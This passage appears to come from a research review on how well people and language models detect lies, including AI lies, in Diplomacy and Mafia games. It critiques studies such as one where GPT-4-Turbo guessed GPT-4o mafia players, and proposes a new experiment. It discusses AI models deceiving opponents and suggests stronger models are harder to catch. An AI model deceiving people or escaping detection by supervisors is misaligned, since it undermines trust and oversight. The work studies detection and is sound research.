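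Players can also find evidence later that was not in the original message. In a survey cited by Bond and DePaulo, people describing how they had discovered a lie seldom mentioned the liar's behaviour at the time. They had usually found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or another person. A Diplomacy player may learn that Italy lied because England forwards Italy's messages, as happened in the game between the expert and the beginner. Static studies exclude such discoveries by asking for a judgement on the spot.

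### What a wrong judgement costs

Only about 12% of the groups in Bond and DePaulo's collection had a special incentive to judge correctly. Players in a live game have one, because they may lose territory by believing a false promise or lose an alliance by doubting an honest ally.

These costs affect when it makes sense to doubt a message. Suppose a player thinks a promise is false with probability p. Believing a false promise costs L, and doubting a true one costs C. Doubt is the better choice when

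pL > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(C + L)

If a betrayal would do a player four times as much harm as offending an ally, the player should take precautions whenever the chance of a lie exceeds 20%. Someone who is judging written text and wants only to be right should call a message a lie when the chance exceeds 50%. Two people who are equally good at detecting lies can therefore respond differently to the same message because they have different things to lose.

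It is unknown whether these stakes make players better at telling lies from truths. Bond and DePaulo analyse the speaker's motivation but not the judge's, and the game studies do not compare players with high and low stakes. High stakes could encourage careful reading, but a player trying to win also has less attention to spare for judging each message.

Marks may not reflect these decisions either. A player can mark a promise as true because they think it is probably sincere, and still leave an army behind in case it isn't. The army would be better evidence of the player's doubt than the mark.

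### Expected but rare lies

Diplomacy players know that others will lie to them, yet about 95% of the messages in the human-only games were truthful. In a typical study where people judge written text, half the messages are lies.

Suppose a static judge read 1,000 Diplomacy messages, 84 of them lies (the rate in the two test games), and suspected lies and truths at the same rates as before. The judge would catch 47% of the lies, or about 39, but would also doubt 39% of the 916 truths, or about 357. One accusation in ten would be right, compared with one in four for the real players.

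People probably would not keep the same habits, because players who learn that most messages are true have good reason to accuse less often. The hypothetical judge catches more than twice as many lies but would lose most of his allies in the process. Low recall in Diplomacy therefore does not by itself show that players are more gullible than static judges.

In hidden-role games such as Mafia, a mafia member's claim to be innocent is always false, even if most of the player's other statements are true. Bystanders know how many players are mafia, but they can't know how many statements are lies.

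### Suspecting a machine changes the exchange

A player who suspects that another player is an AI can lie to it, vote against it or refuse its deals, while someone reading a transcript can't change what happened. The bargaining experiment with false "AI" labels and the disclosed games with Cicero suggest that people treat other players worse when they think those players are machines.

These reactions change the evidence that players later judge. If people break off talks with a suspected machine, it has fewer chances to make false promises, and they have fewer chances to catch one. If they threaten it, its replies may sound more evasive. Good evidence shows that people treat supposed machines differently, but none shows that this makes them better or worse at recognising a machine's lies.

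### A model in place of the human reader

Recruiting people to read transcripts takes time, so some researchers use a language model instead. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) asked whether AI mafia members are harder to expose than human ones. They ran 35 Mafia games in which GPT-4o played all ten players, two of them mafia. They compared these with 28 of the human games collected by Ibraheem and colleagues, after excluding 16 in which people hadn't voted or had technical trouble.

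GPT-4-Turbo then read each transcript, with the roles of voted-out players removed, and named the two players it thought were mafia. The researchers also cut each transcript off after the first day, the second day and so on, to see how the guesses changed with more information. The first two columns of results show how often the model named at least one mafia member, and the last two show how often it named both.

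| Transcript up to | At least one, AI games | At least one, human games | Both, AI games | Both, human games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31.4% | 46.4% | 0% | 10.7% |
| Day 2 | 51.4% | 57.1% | 8.6% | 10.7% |
| Day 3 | 68.8% | 73.9% | 12.5% | 17.4% |
| Day 4 | 78.0% | 62.5% | 22.0% | 12.5% |
| Average | 52.3% | 58.6% | 8.1% | 12.6% |
| Random guessing | 37.8% | 40.3% | 2.2% | 2.6% |

Kao and colleagues conclude that language models deceive better than people in this game. In their abstract, they describe this result as consistent across days, but it reverses on the fourth day. Only nine AI games and eight human games lasted that long, so the reversal may be due to chance.

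The overall difference may also be due to chance. If all the transcripts were independent, the 95% interval for the difference in the rate of naming at least one mafia member would run from about 7 points higher in the AI games to 20 points higher in the human games. The true uncertainty is greater because the average counts the same game up to four times.

The random baseline is also too easy to beat because it assumes a guess among all the original players, including those killed at night, who can't be mafia. The model had this information, since its explanations mentioned the night killings. In a ten-player game with two players killed, someone who ruled them out and guessed at random among the rest would name at least one mafia member 46% of the time. Ruling out victims may explain part of the improvement from day to day. Accuracy on later days is also measured only in games that lasted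 longer.

The AI transcripts were much longer than the human ones. A GPT-4o message averaged 110 words and a human message 6, and a whole game contained about 29,500 words when AIs played and about 430 when humans did. Players had two and a half minutes to talk each day, so a person in an AI game would have had to read about 3,000 words a minute. A human opponent could not have followed the conversation at that speed, although GPT-4-Turbo could process all of it.

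Kao and colleagues think the long transcripts did not overwhelm the model, because its accuracy rose as it received more days. But extra evidence could raise accuracy even if the model failed to use much of it.

The model also had to distinguish two GPT-4o mafia members from eight AI bystanders with the same style, whereas a human group would be comparing an AI suspect with people. Spotting the mafia could be easier or harder in a game that mixes humans and AIs, depending on whether players took the AI's style as a sign of guilt.

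Rathi and colleagues' results are another reason not to treat a model's guesses as a measure of human ability. When they gave their Turing test transcripts to GPT-4, it was right 36.4% of the time, much less often than the live questioners. It judged the best GPT-4 witness to be human 71% of the time, but real humans only 35% of the time. Its answers matched the students' in 56% of cases, little more than chance.

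Results also depend on which model judges the text and what kind of text it is. *Caught in the Act* (2025) reports that GPT-4o was usually 10% to 20% more accurate than the smaller GPT-4o-mini at recognising deceptive arguments written by AI. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) reports results slightly above chance for hotel reviews and opinions about friends, but nearly 80% for statements from real trials. GPT-4-Turbo's 52% success rate in Mafia therefore describes how that model did on those transcripts, and human players might do better or worse.

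### An experiment that nobody has reported

No study found so far has had both players and outside readers judge the same AI lies from a game. In the closest one, by Rathi and colleagues, questioners and readers judged the same conversations, but they judged who was a machine rather than who was lying, and the two groups came from different populations.

A better experiment could use Mafia games with one AI player, whose secret role is sometimes mafia. Whenever it claims to be a bystander in those games, the researchers know that the claim is false. They could recruit everyone from the same pool and assign them at random to one of three groups:

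- Players take part as usual and privately mark each claim about a role as true or false.
- Spectators see the same chat as it happens and mark the same claims, but cannot write.
- Readers receive the transcript afterwards, up to the same claim, and can take as long as they like.

All three groups would need the same instructions about whether an AI was present and the same payment for correct answers. The researchers would also have to include true claims from bystanders, so that they could measure false accusations as well as caught lies.

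If players judged better than spectators, taking part would have helped them. If spectators judged better than people who only read the transcript, watching the chat live would have helped, perhaps because pauses and typing speed give clues that the text doesn't. Paying some spectators based on whether their side won would test the effect of stakes.

This design would still understate the value of questions, because spectators and readers also benefit from players' good questions. A fourth group could play without being allowed to question the AI. Comparing its transcripts with those of the other groups would show whether questions bring out useful evidence, even for someone who only reads the answers.

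For the experiment to have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing a recall of 20% from one of 30%, each group would need to judge about 290 false claims. If the AI made five such claims per game and one person in each group judged them, that would take about 60 games. Claims from the same game resemble one another, so the experiment would need more games than this.

### From games to other settings

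People who play Diplomacy or Mafia accept that others may lie, so they may be quicker to doubt an AI opponent than customers or colleagues are to doubt an AI assistant.

Permission to lie can also affect how often the AI deceives. In the conquest game of O'Neill and colleagues, telling the AI to deceive when necessary made deceptive messages far more common. Lies that a model is instructed to tell may be easier or harder to notice than misleading statements it makes without such an instruction.

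Participants in these studies were mostly volunteers from narrow groups. Diplomacy enthusiasts have practised spotting lies for years, while many of the Mafia players were strangers doing a short paid task. Several of the studies, such as TuringHotel, were also very small. Their samples are enough to detect a large effect, but not to measure how detection varies with age, language or experience with AI.

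Players see only the messages they receive and have a few minutes to respond, whereas someone supervising an AI system may be able to read all of its messages, inspect its recorded reasoning or run the same situation again. In the Cicero games, for instance, the researchers could compare messages with a log of plans that no opponent saw. But a supervisor may have far more text to check than a player does, and no particular reason to expect a lie. Results from games could therefore understate or overstate how well supervisors would detect deception, and the studies don't show which.

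The age of the models may be the most serious limit. Cicero dates from 2022, the trained Werewolf player used GPT-3.5, and the AIs in DoppelBot and *Hidden in Plain Text* ran on OpenAI models from 2024. All are far behind the leading models of late 2026. Static studies are easier to update. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), for example, had people judge answers from GPT-5, though the version it used was more than a year old by October 2026.

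Some signs suggest that stronger models will be harder to catch. In *Caught in the Act*, a classifier rated 66.5% of the arguments from a small Qwen model told to deceive as deceptive, and 79.2% of those from a model about nine times the size. Mafia players also found the larger Llama model harder to recognise than the small one, though the larger one may have written less. A newer model might stay consistent for longer and make only promises that are plausible given the board. That would remove many of the contradictions that players noticed in older programs, but players could still compare its promises with its moves.
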